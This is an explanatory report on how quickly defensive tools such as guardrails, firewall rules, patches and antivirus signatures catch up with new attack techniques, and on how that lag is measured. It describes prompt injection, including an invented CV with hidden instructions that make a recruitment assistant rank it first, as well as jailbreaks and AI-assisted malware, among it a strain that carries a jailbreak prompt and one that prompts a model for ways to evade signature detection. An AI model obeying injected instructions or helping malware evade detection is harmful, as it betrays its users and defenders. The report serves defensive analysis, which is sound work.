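# How fast defensive tools catch up with AI attack techniques, and what causes the delay

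## What has to happen before a tool stops a new attack

Defensive lag is the time between the first appearance of an attack technique and when the tools that defenders actually run can stop it. An attack technique is a general method of attack that has many variants. A defensive tool is a product or service that detects, blocks or repairs, such as antivirus software, a set of firewall rules or a patch. Some lag is almost unavoidable because toolmakers usually learn of a technique only after someone has used or published it. AI affects the lag in two ways, since organisations now run AI systems that attackers can fool, and attackers use AI to write and carry out attacks on everything else.

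### Attacks on AI systems and attacks carried out with AI

The best-known attacks on AI systems in use are adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection. An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, so that a machine-learning model misjudges it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of black and white stickers that make a classifier misread a road sign.

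A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker is the user, who is trying to get around the developer's restrictions.

In prompt injection the user is normally the victim. Someone hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them against its user's interest. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post of December 2025 from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, imagines a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The weakness lies deep. A language model receives its instructions and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between the two. (Vassilev and colleagues use "prompt injection" more broadly, to include instructions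 that the user types, and call the hidden kind "indirect".)

Attacks carried out with AI have more conventional targets. Some malware now calls a language model while it runs. According to Google researchers cited in Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025), the first known case in a real attack involved two strains, PromptFlux and PromptSteal, which use models to generate scripts and disguise their own code during an attack.

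AI can also write exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a criminal group's exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that someone uses or knows about before the software's maker has a fix. The analysts had high confidence that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the code, partly because the script included an invented severity score. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attack traffic, reported that in August and September 2026 an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to break into at least 440 installations of the print-management software PaperCut.

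The two groups overlap. PromptSpy, Android malware described in the Google report, contains a jailbreak prompt meant to get past the safety filters of the model it calls. The distinction is still useful to a defender because older tools still apply to malware and exploits written by a model. An ordinary web firewall stopped the PaperCut agents in at least one case, but it would do little to help a recruiter whose assistant has read a dishonest CV.

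### The tools, who ships them and who installs them

| Tool | What it does | Who ships it | Who puts it into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antivirus and endpoint monitoring | Checks files for known malware and watches what programs do on a computer or phone | Security companies and makers of operating systems | Mostly automatic updates, under settings that the owner or IT department controls |
| Network and web-firewall rules | Block traffic that looks like an attack before it reaches the machine behind | Firewall and cloud companies | The provider, where rules block by default; otherwise the customer |
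| Vulnerability scanners | Search an organisation's machines for software with known flaws | Scanner companies | The security team, which must then act on the findings |
| Patches | Repair the flaw in the software | The software's maker | Whoever runs the software |
| Guardrails | Check what goes into or comes out of a language model, usually with a separate classifier | Model developers and specialist companies | The model's provider or the developer of the application |
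| Retraining | Changes the model itself so that fewer attacks work on it | The model's developer | The developer, for a hosted model; for a downloaded one, whoever runs the copy |

These tools offer quite different levels of protection. A scanner doesn't block attacks, and a firewall rule blocks attempts to exploit a flaw without fixing it, so firewall companies still tell customers to patch. For example, a serious flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, let outsiders run their own code on a server (CVE-2025-55182 in the public catalogue). Cloudflare (2025), whose network filters traffic for many websites, released a firewall rule against it on 2 December 2025 and in the same announcement urged customers to update React immediately.

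A guardrail adds a filter around a model but leaves the model as easy to fool as before. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can fool the filter too, and that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. Retraining changes the model itself. One form of it, adversarial training, teaches the model using adversarial examples with their correct labels, which usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

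### The six stages

The closest published model of how a defence is developed and deployed is *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. Its phases are discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Because these phases were written for flaws in products, this section adapts them slightly to cover any attack technique and any defensive tool. The adapted version has six stages: notice, reproduce, build, test, release and install. CERT/CC includes building and testing under remediation, but they are separate stages here because they fail for different reasons.

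This section uses an invented example to illustrate the stages. On 2 March, a job applicant hides instructions in a CV using a method nobody has used before, and a recruitment firm's AI assistant ranks the CV first. The firm protects the assistant with a guardrail from a specialist company.

Nobody notices the attack for three weeks. On 23 March a recruiter wonders why an unqualified candidate ranked first, looks at the raw text of the file and writes to the guardrail company. Victims, outside researchers and the threat-intelligence teams of large companies all find and report attacks. An attack can go unreported if it leaves no trace, or if the person who sees the trace does not know whom to tell. David C advises operators to consider logging all of the model's inputs and outputs, along with its calls to other software, because an attacker will probably need several tries and the failed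 ones may give an early warning.

An analyst at the guardrail company must then reproduce the attack, and does so on 30 March. Until then, the company cannot tell whether the report describes a new technique or a misunderstanding, and it has no working attack to test a defence against. Reports can also wait in a queue at this stage because vendors rank them before acting. According to an older guide from CERT/CC, each recipient of a report may need to validate it independently. AI can make attacks harder to reproduce because a language model can answer the same input differently on two runs, and malware that depends on a remote model may do nothing in the laboratory once the model's provider has closed the attacker's account.

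By 13 April the company's engineers have collected variants of the hidden instruction and trained the classifier on them. Engineers at another company might instead build a malware signature, a firewall rule or a patch. This stage can stop altogether if nobody knows a fix. Developers can prevent SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command, by writing queries so that the database never treats the input as a command. David C argues that prompt injection may never have an equivalent fix, because the model does not separate instructions from data. Without a fix, developers can only make the attack less likely to work and less harmful when it does, for instance by denying privileged tools to an assistant that reads email from strangers.

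Testing has to show that the new defence stops the attack and doesn't block honest users. The second is often harder. Suppose the recruitment firm receives 10,000 honest CVs for every hostile one. A guardrail that wrongly rejects one honest CV in a hundred will turn away 100 honest applicants for each attack it catches, and the firm will probably switch it off. In the invented case, the first version rejects technical writers, because their CVs are full of sample instructions. The engineers adjust it, and it passes on 27 April.

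The company releases the new version on 4 May. It is mostly the vendor's decision whether to send the change to everyone at once or to a few customers first. The response to the React flaw shows the risk of sending a change to everyone at once. On 5 December 2025, three days after releasing its first rule against the flaw, Cloudflare was increasing how much of each web request its firewall could inspect. According to Cyber Daily, engineers switched off an internal testing tool during that rollout, and this second change went to the whole network at once and set off a bug in an older system. Cloudflare confirmed the same day that its work against the React flaw, not an attack, had triggered the failure. Cloudflare (2025) reported two weeks later that for about 25 minutes its network had failed to serve traffic for 28% of the applications behind it. A vendor with that experience has good reason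 to go slower next time, which lengthens the lag.

Installation is the stage that the tool's maker controls least. The recruitment firm accepts automatic updates and has the new guardrail on 4 May, 63 days after the first attack. A second firm with the same product sets new rules to only record suspicious files until its IT department has reviewed the rules, and it turns on blocking on 15 June, after 105 days. CERT/CC makes the deployer, the organisation that runs the product, responsible for ranking fixes, and a deployer with many fixes waiting may put this one near the bottom. A hosted language model nearly skips this stage, because the developer replaces the model on its own servers. The stage still applies in full to models whose weights people have downloaded, since the developer cannot update those copies.

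The older CERT/CC guide notes that phases sometimes occur out of order or recur, and both happened with the React flaw. Cloudflare heard of the flaw from security partners and had its rule running before the official announcement. On 10 December, eight days after the first rule, Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) listed an "improved detection" for the same flaw.

### Stopping an instance and covering a technique

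Back at the first recruitment firm, an applicant on 20 May rewrites the hidden instruction in a language that the engineers had left out of their examples. The guardrail lets it through. What the firm installed on 4 May stopped certain instances, an instance being one concrete use of a technique, such as a single malware file or a single prompt. Coverage means more than that: the tool can stop the technique, including variants that its makers have not seen. Neither the 63 days nor the 105 days is therefore the lag for this technique, which is still running. (How to put dates on coverage is a problem of its own.)

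The gap between blocking one instance of an attack and blocking the technique is widest where attackers can most easily produce variants. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endlessly many ways. Malware makers have long altered their files to escape signatures, and a language model can do this for them. The Google analysts mention a strain called HonestCue that prompts a model for new ways to disguise its code, with the aim of evading signature-based detection. Google is correspondingly careful in its statement about PromptSpy, telling Android users that Play Protect, the malware scanner on their phones, protects them against "known versions".

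If a patch removes a flaw, every exploit that depended on the flaw stops working at once, however it was written. Guardrails and signatures seldom provide such complete protection. When a vendor announces that its product "detects" a new attack, the product may detect only the published sample.

### From a published defence to working protection

Researchers often publish a defence soon after an attack, but at that point the defence is usually still in the build stage, because it has only been shown to work on the researchers' own models against the attacks they chose to try. Vassilev and colleagues say that research on adversarial examples has a history of defences that looked sound against weak attackers and then fell to stronger ones. They ask for adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it.

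A defence that survives such a test may still cost too much to sell. One proposal for language models, SmoothLLM, runs many slightly altered copies of each prompt and combines the answers, so the operator pays for several model calls instead of one, and the combined answer may be worse. Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a model behaves correctly, is limited by computing power. Somebody also has to turn the idea into software, maintain it and handle complaints when it blocks the wrong thing, and researchers who publish defences rarely commit to doing this work.

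Even after a vendor releases a defense, customers may not be protected until they turn it on or install it. Cloudflare's React rule blocked by default, but the company still told paying customers to check that its managed rules were on, and the rule protected only traffic that passed through its firewall. Fastly, a competitor, also released a rule on 2 December. Its later notice, *CVE-2025-55182 virtual patch enabled by default* (2025), announced immediate blocking for every customer of its newer firewall, which implies that some of them had the rule available but inactive until then. Patches depend even more on the people who run the software. PaperCut published its security advisory on 27 August 2026, and the break-ins that GreyNoise recorded began four days later, when a patched version was already available.

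## Fixing the dates and calculating the lag

In the invented example, the two recruitment firms waited 63 and 105 days for protection if we count from the first use, or 42 and 84 days if we count from the recruiter's report three weeks later. Both counts are correct, so anyone who compares published lags has to check which events the researchers counted from and to, and how they handled techniques that no tool could yet stop.

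### Where the clock starts

First use is the natural starting point, because attackers benefit from a technique from that day on. But it is also the least certain date, since victims may find the traces months later or never. Companies that do report a first attack often give only the month or quarter, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, an article on flaws that attackers exploited in 2023.

The date of the first private report is a fairer starting point for judging a vendor, which can hardly work on an attack it has not heard of. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) explains that the term "zero-day" refers to the number of days the vendor has known about the flaw. But outsiders often cannot find the date of the report. *The CVE Wayback Machine* (Pauley, Barford and McDaniel, 2023), an academic study of 63 exploited flaws, had to infer it from the earliest known date for each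 flaw.

The date of first publication is much easier to find, because CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, records when each entry appeared. But Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which tracks exploited flaws, indicated to Infosecurity Magazine that the entry date is an imperfect stand-in for first disclosure (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026).

The last candidate is the date when attack code first becomes public, which lets less skilled attackers join in. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) lists nine flaws that were attacked within two days of the code appearing. A later analysis of 2023 by Mandiant, the security company where the three worked, found no consistent link between the release of code and the timing of attacks, so the effect probably depends on the flaw. With a jailbreak, the published prompt is the working attack,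 so this date usually coincides with publication.

These events don't happen in a fixed order. Baker (2021), in *The Flaw of Averages in Averaging Flaws*, dated six milestones for each of 473 exploited flaws, including the catalogue entry, the patch and the first public code. Only 16% of the flaws followed the most common sequence, and the rest followed more than a hundred others. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of days therefore won't convert a lag measured from one event into a lag measured from another.

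A flaw in Fortinet's remote-access software (CVE-2022-42475) shows how much the choice can matter. According to the technology news site TechTarget, Fortinet patched the flaw on 28 November 2022 without saying so, told customers privately on 7 December, and disclosed it publicly on 12 December. Fortinet knew of one attack but did not specify whether it came before the patch, so nobody outside the company can start the clock at first use. Suppose that attackers then broke into another company on 10 December, and that this company installed the patch on 19 December. (Both of these dates are invented.)

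| Clock starts at | Days until the attack | Days until installation |
|---|---|---|
| Silent patch, 28 November | +12 | 21 |
| Private notice, 7 December | +3 | 12 |
| Public disclosure, 12 December | −2 | 7 |

The company had twelve days to protect itself after the patch was released, but the attack came before disclosure. Measuring from disclosure is closer to the company's experience if it missed the private notice, because it then had no particular reason to hurry before 12 December. Researchers at the security company Rapid7 similarly objected that the silent patch let attackers study the fix and build an exploit before customers knew there was anything to install.

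### Where the clock stops

The earliest point at which the lag could end is the first rule or signature against the attack. Using that date tends to make the toolmaker look faster than it was, because a first rule may fall well short of covering the attack. Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component that many programs contain, became public in December 2021. Pauley and colleagues describe how attackers disguised their requests to get past simple early rules, so the rule-writers had to issue further batches. A lag measured only to the first batch excludes the period in which disguised requests still got through.

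Vendors usually announce the date of general release, but a release can reach different users on different dates. Cisco gives its network detection rules to paying customers first and to non-commercial users 30 days later. Pauley and colleagues count a flaw as defended from the day Cisco releases a rule, assuming that customers install it immediately.

The date when half of users have installed a tool is the best end date for studying what defenders actually run. It is also the hardest to obtain, because the researcher needs data from many customers' machines. The one-half threshold is a convention, and the other half of users are still exposed on that date.

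Researchers must also decide whether to weight each flaw or each attack equally. Pauley and colleagues rented about 300 cloud servers at a time, let anyone connect, and replaced each server after roughly ten minutes. Over two years the servers received 146,000 attempts to exploit the 63 flaws. For 56% of the flaws, a detection rule existed before the first attempt. But 95% of the attempts came after a rule existed, because attackers keep trying a flaw for months or years. The 95% figure is a reasonable guide for an ordinary organisation that installs rules at once, while the 56% figure is more relevant to one that attackers tend to target early.

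### Techniques that are still uncovered

On the day of any count, some techniques will still have no coverage. Statisticians call these cases censored because the count gives only a minimum lag, such as 90 days.

In a hypothetical set of ten attack techniques, toolmakers covered six after 3, 5, 8, 20, 45 and 120 days. The other four were still uncovered on the day of the count, after 30, 90, 200 and 400 days in use. The median lag for the six covered techniques is 14 days, which is too low because it leaves out the four uncovered ones. Three of those have already gone uncovered for longer than at least five of the six covered techniques did. Treating all four as covered on the day of the count raises the median to 37.5 days, which is still too low because their actual lags will be longer.

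The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard method from medical statistics, uses each open case for as long as it was under observation and then drops it. For each day on which a technique gains coverage, *n* is the number of techniques that were still uncovered and under observation just before, and *d* is the number that gained coverage that day. The fraction that remained uncovered through that day is 1 − *d*/*n*. Multiplying these fractions up to day *t* gives S(*t*), the estimated share of techniques still uncovered after *t* days.

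| Day | Uncovered and under observation (*n*) | Newly covered (*d*) | 1 − *d*/*n* | S(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.60 |
| 45 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.48 |
| 120 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.32 |

Between days 20 and 45, the number of techniques under observation falls from six to five, because the one with only 30 days of history drops out without being counted as covered. The median is the first day on which the estimated share of techniques still uncovered is one half or less. That is day 45, more than three times the figure from the covered techniques alone.

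With only ten cases, a rough 95% interval for the share of techniques still uncovered at day 45 runs from 16% to 80%. The table also ends with a share of 0.32 still uncovered, so these data cannot show whether the slowest third of techniques will gain coverage in a year, in ten years or never.

The method assumes that techniques that drop out had the same prospects as those that stay. When the count is made on a single day, the techniques that drop out early are the newest. If toolmakers have recently become faster, or if new techniques are harder to stop, the assumption fails and the median of 45 doesn't describe either the old techniques or the new ones.

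### Mandiant's time to exploit

The best-known published figures measure only how fast attackers are. Time to exploit is the time from a software flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack, and it is negative when the attack comes first. Time to exploit helps establish when an exposure window opens, meaning the period when attackers can use a technique and a given defender is not yet covered. When the window closes depends on the defender's tools.

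Mandiant's mean time to exploit was 63 days for 2018–19, 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, and 32 days for 2021–22, according to Duo's *Time-to-Exploit*. It dropped to 5 days for 2023, as Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports, and to −1 for 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026). For 2025, Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives an estimate of −7. (Whether AI had any part in the fall is a separate question.)

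Sources differ on when time-to-exploit starts. Duo describes exploitation as coming before or after public disclosure, and the Mandiant researchers it quotes also refer to the time between disclosure and exploitation. Mandiant's reports, however, measure from the patch. Metrick and colleagues counted the days between a patch and the first observed attack, and Kutscher explains the −7 figure as exploitation before a patch is released. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, posted by a Google community manager (matthewnichols, 2024), also separates zero-days from later exploits by whether a patch was available.

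Measuring from disclosure instead of from the patch can change the sign of the result. Metrick and colleagues found that patches followed disclosure by about 9 days on average, although vendors released 59% of patches on the day of disclosure. If the average gap was the same in 2025, which may not be true, a mean of −7 days from the patch would be about +2 days from disclosure.

Using a mean at all can also mislead. Suppose attackers exploit eight flaws five days after the patch and two flaws 55 days before it. The mean is (8 × 5 − 2 × 55) ÷ 10 = −7 days, while the median is +5. Anyone who patches within four days fixes eight of the ten flaws before attackers exploit them, but a defender who reads only the mean may conclude that patching is hopeless.

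In Mandiant's real data, the mean has been misleading in the opposite direction. In 2023 it was +5 days, but attackers had used 97 of the 138 flaws before a patch existed, so the median must have been below zero. Such zero-days also made up 62% of the flaws from 2021–22, when the mean was +32 days, and 58% of the 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019 that Metrick and colleagues studied. More than half of the flaws in each sample were therefore attacked before they were patched, and the mean crossing zero in 2024 did not mark a change for the typical flaw. *The find-fix asymmetry*, published on the personal website xm4ch1ne (2026), repeats the series but treats the values as medians, so it dates the typical flaw's shift to exploitation before a patch several years too late.

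A small number of very late attacks probably kept the early means so high. Metrick and colleagues mention two flaws, with catalogue numbers from 2010 and 2012, whose first observed exploitation came in 2019. In a sample of 60, one flaw that attackers first use nine years after the patch adds about 55 days to the mean.

Those two flaws also point to a change in how Mandiant chose its samples. The 2020 study included flaws that either received a catalogue number or came under attack between early 2018 and autumn 2019, so old flaws could qualify. The 2023 analysis covered only flaws disclosed in 2023, and Mandiant published it by October 2024, so it could not include an attack nine years after the patch. If the 63-day mean comes from the earlier sample, part of the fall to 5 days is due to the change in sampling rather than faster attacks.

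Censoring affects the series too. Among the 246 flaws from 2021–22, seven (fewer than 3%) had been exploited but still had no patch, which left Mandiant without a date to measure from. Mandiant ended the count for these seven at the end of the year in question. Without that cutoff, the mean would have been 20 days instead of 32. The adjustment also confirms that Mandiant measures from the patch date, since a missing patch would not matter if it measured from disclosure.

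A defender who wants to know how quickly to patch would do better to look only at flaws that attackers first exploited after the patch. Mandiant's researchers thought attackers might have become slightly slower to exploit these flaws in 2021–22, even as zero-days pulled the overall mean down. For 2023, Mandiant again reported faster exploitation after disclosure.

### What VulnCheck, Rapid7 and Cogent count

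Three other companies publish related measures. Like Mandiant, they all sell security products or services, and alarming figures help their sales. That incentive is a reason to examine their counting rules, though not to dismiss their numbers.

VulnCheck keeps a list of exploited flaws and reports what share of them attackers used on or before the day the catalogue entry appeared. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives the figures for 2025, and *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives those for the following six months. Rapid7 (2026) measures how long newly published flaws take to reach the list of known exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. Cogent's *The Detection Gap* (2026) covers 69,159 flaws and measures how long vulnerability scanner makers take to add a check for each.

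| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck: share exploited on or before publication | Catalogue entry | Earliest evidence of an attack | 23.6% in 2024, 29.0% in 2025, 23.4% in the first half of 2026 |
| Rapid7: median time to listing | Catalogue entry | CISA lists the flaw | Fell from 8.5 to 5.0 days in 2025 |
| Cogent: median scanner lag | Catalogue entry | A scanner company adds a check | 2.7 days |

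VulnCheck's share shows no steady trend. Over the same period, its median time from publication to evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, so someone could use the same company's data to report that attacks are getting slower or faster. The full distribution is more useful than either figure. Of the 495 flaws in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 116 came under attack by the day of publication and another 75 within the following month, but the first evidence for 148 of them came more than a year after publication.

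The median of 80 days and the mean of −7 differ so widely because the two companies count different things. VulnCheck includes any flaw with new evidence of exploitation, however old the flaw is, and a third of the 2026 cases involve website-publishing software, mostly WordPress plugins. VulnCheck also publishes some of the catalogue entries itself, including those for 81 of the 884 flaws in its 2025 count. When someone creates an entry because attacks are already under way, the flaw counts as exploited before publication, even if people had known about it for years. Garrity warns that not every flaw exploited on the day of publication is a zero-day.

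Rapid7's measure ends when CISA adds a flaw to its list, which happens only after CISA learns of an attack and confirms it. The median will therefore fall if CISA works faster, even if attackers don't change what they do. For half of the 44 flaws whose dates Pauley and colleagues could compare with CISA's, the cloud servers had recorded attacks more than 30 days before CISA listed the flaw. Rapid7's figure also leaves out most of the flaws that VulnCheck knows attackers used, because CISA added only 245 flaws in 2025, while VulnCheck added 884.

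Cogent's scanner lag is the only one of the three that measures a defensive tool. Its median of 2.7 days covers only flaws that did get a check. Cogent also reports that more than 54% of the flaws published since January 2025 have no check from Tenable, Qualys or Rapid7, the three scanner companies it examined. A Kaplan–Meier curve that included these flaws would probably never fall to one half, so there would be no median to report. Scanner companies may never cover many of them, because few of their customers run the affected software. Coverage is better where attackers are active. Duo's *Public Exploits Give Attackers a Head Start* reports, from the study behind Baker's article, that scanners could detect nearly 80% of flaws within two days of the patch.

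Cogent's most dramatic result, a fall in average time to exploit from 125.3 days to 0.5 days between January 2025 and April 2026, needs more caution. Flaws published in the most recent months have had little time for slow exploits to appear. If exploits always appeared 1, 10, 100 and 400 days after publication, a researcher counting at the end of April 2026 would find all four for flaws from mid-January 2025, with an average of 128 days. For flaws from mid-April 2026, the researcher would find only the first two, with an average of 5.5 days. Unless Cogent corrected for this, its figures would show a steep fall even if nothing had changed. Garrity handles the same problem by shading the recent, incomplete periods in VulnCheck's charts and warning that their bars will grow.

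### Attacks that nobody noticed

All of these companies can count only the attacks that somebody noticed. Metrick and colleagues call their own figures conservative because attackers had probably exploited some flaws before the first recorded attack, which would make the true time to exploit shorter than the published one. If nobody notices an attack on a flaw, the flaw is missing from the data.

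The source of the data may have a very large effect on the share of flaws that appear to be exploited before a patch. Metrick and colleagues found that attackers had used 58% of exploited flaws before the patch. In the study of 473 flaws that Duo describes, from roughly the same years, the share was about 10%. That study used data from Fortinet's security appliances, which monitor traffic at many ordinary organisations and mostly recognise attacks that somebody has already described. Mandiant's investigators study break-ins in detail afterwards, and its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) is based on investigations of targeted attacks. Such investigators are more likely to find a secret exploit, and their sample contains fewer of the routine attacks that appliances record by the thousand.

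Better detection can also create a downward trend in the mean time to exploit. The mean would fall whether attackers were using more zero-days or investigators were catching more of the ones they use. Help Net Security mentions improved detection as a possible reason for the high share of zero-days in 2023.

Stored records can recover some of the missing dates. Pauley and colleagues kept two years of traffic and then ran Cisco's rules over all of it, including traffic that had arrived before the rules existed. For about 10% of the flaws, they found attacks that came before the flaw was published, sometimes by hundreds of days, although a few of these attackers were probably aiming at other software with a similar weakness. The servers recorded only attacks that reached their rented addresses, so they missed those aimed at chosen victims. An organisation that logs everything its language model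 reads could run a new prompt injection detector over those logs, and might find that a technique was first used well before it was first reported.

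## Malware, from first sample to detection

Malware is better documented than most attacks because each sample is a file that researchers can store, date and scan again with later tools. Since the 2000s, researchers have used these samples to measure how long antivirus products take to start detecting them. They usually measure this delay for individual files rather than for the techniques behind them.

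### How a file becomes a detection

Suppose a thief emails a few hundred accountants a password stealer disguised as an invoice. Security companies can get a copy in several ways. They run decoy computers and mailboxes set up only to attract attacks, and their customers' machines send them unfamiliar programs. Anyone can also upload the file to VirusTotal, a Google service that passes it to about 70 antivirus engines and shows each engine's verdict. If the thief had emailed only one accountant, the file might never have reached a security company.

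Companies receive far more files than people can examine, so software first groups each new one with known families, which are sets of malicious programs that share code. Antiy (2023), an antivirus maker, issued 84 updates to its database in the first week of July 2023, adding 86 new families and 10,755 new variants. Much of the work is therefore recognising modified versions of old programs, and analysts can use the grouping to see whether an existing detection needs only a small extension.

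The quickest detection to make is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. A hash almost never flags an innocent program, but it catches no variants, because changing one byte of the file produces a completely different hash. A pattern signature looks for a particular stretch of code or text and catches every variant that keeps it, so the number of variants it catches depends on which stretch the analyst picks. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) lists a Symantec signature for attacks on a flaw in Microsoft Paint. The signature matched 127 different files, presumably because it described something that all attacks on the flaw had in common.

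A behavioural rule identifies malware by what it does rather than what the file looks like, for instance an "invoice" that starts reading the browser's saved passwords. It can catch unseen variants as long as they do the same thing. But the program has to run first, either in a sandbox (a sealed-off test machine) or on the user's computer, and the rule may also match legitimate programs that do similar things, such as password managers.

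With cloud lookup, the accountant's antivirus software checks a file against the antivirus company's servers before letting it run. A new detection takes effect as soon as the company adds it to the servers, which almost eliminates the release and install stages. If the servers only compare hashes, variants still get through. Some companies also score files by reputation, and a program that hardly any other computer has downloaded gets a poor score. This helps against variants because a newly altered file is rare, but software that a small firm wrote for itself is also rare and gets a poor score too.

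Many products also contain a classifier, a machine-learning model trained on large collections of malicious and harmless files. Retraining it on the new stealer can help it detect variants that resemble the training examples, although attackers can alter files to fool it. The company also has to test the new model on harmless files, which takes longer than blocking a hash. The company may therefore detect the original file within hours but need weeks to detect the next version reliably.

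### How long engines missed new files

Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian (*CloudAV*, 2008) tested ten antivirus engines on 7,220 malware samples collected over the year to November 2007. They updated every engine the day after collection ended, froze it, and compared detection rates by the age of the sample. The average engine recognised 82% of the whole year's samples, about 60% of those from the last week and 52% of those from the last day. Detection of the last week's samples ranged from about 40% for the weakest engine to nearly 79% for the best.

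The study's best-known figure is 48 days, which its summary gives as the average time an antivirus engine takes to detect a new threat, but this figure is based on McAfee alone. The researchers checked a year of McAfee's weekly signature files to find which update first detected each sample. The 48-day average covers the 5,147 samples that the updates detected. They never detected the other 2,073.

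The average leaves out those 2,073 censored cases, and it includes samples collected late in the year only if McAfee detected them within weeks. Both effects make 48 days too low an estimate for all the samples. The count also started when a decoy or web crawler picked up the file, which may have been well after its first use. However, the test covered only signature files, and a customer may have had other protection that stopped some of this malware sooner.

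Oberheide and colleagues proposed running all ten engines on a central server. Together, the engines recognised 88% of day-old samples and 98% of the full year's. The server would also keep every file and rescan the archive after each signature update, so an organisation could find out which of its computers had opened a file that later proved malicious. Rescanning can shorten the time a machine stays infected, but it doesn't speed up the first detection.

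### Zero-day attacks that ran for months

Bilge and Dumitras measured how long zero-day attacks run before the flaw becomes public. They used Symantec's signatures to identify which malicious files exploited which flaws, then searched for those files in a record of the programs that 11 million computers had downloaded since February 2008. They identified a zero-day attack when a file appeared in the record before the flaw it exploited became public.

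They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which had no previously reported zero-day attacks. The attacks had run for 19 days to 30 months before disclosure, with a median of eight months and an average of 312 days, although the start and disclosure dates they list give an average of about 360 days. They advise treating the durations as lower bounds, particularly for attacks near the start of the record. The earliest files for two of the flaws, including one that the Stuxnet worm exploited, date from February 2008, when the record begins, so those attacks may well have started earlier.

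The method depends on finding an identical file before and after disclosure. It missed 24 zero-days that Symantec's analysts had reported for the same years, mostly because the attackers had varied their files. The 18 flaws it found therefore reflect attackers who reused files, and it is hard to know whether more careful attackers stayed hidden for longer.

Before disclosure, 15 of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, so the 312 days should not be read as the time an ordinary organisation spent under attack. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose to between 2 and 100,000 times its earlier level, and new malicious files appeared at between 183 and 85,000 times the earlier rate. A company that attackers had not singled out was probably in more danger in the weeks after disclosure than in all the months before it, even though antivirus makers could by then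 write signatures.

### How long VirusTotal's verdicts take to settle

Researchers now often use VirusTotal to decide when a file became detectable. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020) tested whether its verdicts are stable enough for this. They chose 14,423 Windows programs that users first uploaded on 31 August 2018. At least one anti-malware engine flagged about half of them that day. The researchers had the engines rescan every file daily for 396 days and analysed the results from 65 engines.

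The engines changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times. More than half of these changes were brief glitches in which a verdict flipped and flipped back, usually the next day. About two-thirds of all changes coincided with an update to the engine, but in 15% of cases the same version of an engine gave different answers on consecutive days. By day 50, the verdicts had settled for good on only 9% of the files, almost exactly the share that no engine ever flagged. An earlier study had assumed that verdicts settle four weeks after upload.

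Researchers can largely avoid the problem by counting a file as malicious only when several engines agree. With a threshold of one engine, 42% of the files were labeled malicious on some days of the study and clean on others. Requiring two engines cuts that to 3%, and any threshold from 2 to 31 keeps it below 10%. Of the 93 research papers whose methods Zhu and colleagues could classify, 50 used a threshold of one. The day any engine first detects a file is therefore a poor end date for measuring a lag. A day when five or ten engines agree is better, although some engines follow others so closely that ten verdicts may amount to far fewer independent ones.

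VirusTotal can also make the lag look longer than it is for customers. According to SecurityWeek, the service inspects files without running them and so relies heavily on signatures. An antivirus product may miss a file on VirusTotal but still stop it on a real computer once it runs and starts doing something malicious.

A newer study suggests that detection improves little after the first month. Haq, Abhishta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making*, followed 1,500 samples that people had sent to a public malware library in mid-November 2023. On average, the share of VirusTotal engines detecting a sample rose from about 64% to almost 69% over the first 30 days, then stayed flat for the remaining 60. But the first scan came four to eleven days after submission, so the study missed the period when engines were probably improving fastest.

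This 64% isn't comparable with the 60% for CloudAV's engines on week-old samples in 2007, because Oberheide and colleagues tested ten popular products, while Haq and colleagues counted every engine on VirusTotal, including weak ones. The similar figures therefore don't show that antivirus software has barely improved.

Haq and colleagues also examined single scans of 635,000 older samples and found that detection varied widely by malware family. On average, 72% of engines detected a sample of Emotet, but only 39% detected a sample of sLoad, even though the collection held 21,000 sLoad samples. On the 20 most common families, 9 of 87 engines detected more than 95% of samples on average, while the median engine detected 72%. For a buyer, the choice of engine therefore seems to matter more than giving an engine an extra month to catch up.

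### Malware that calls a language model

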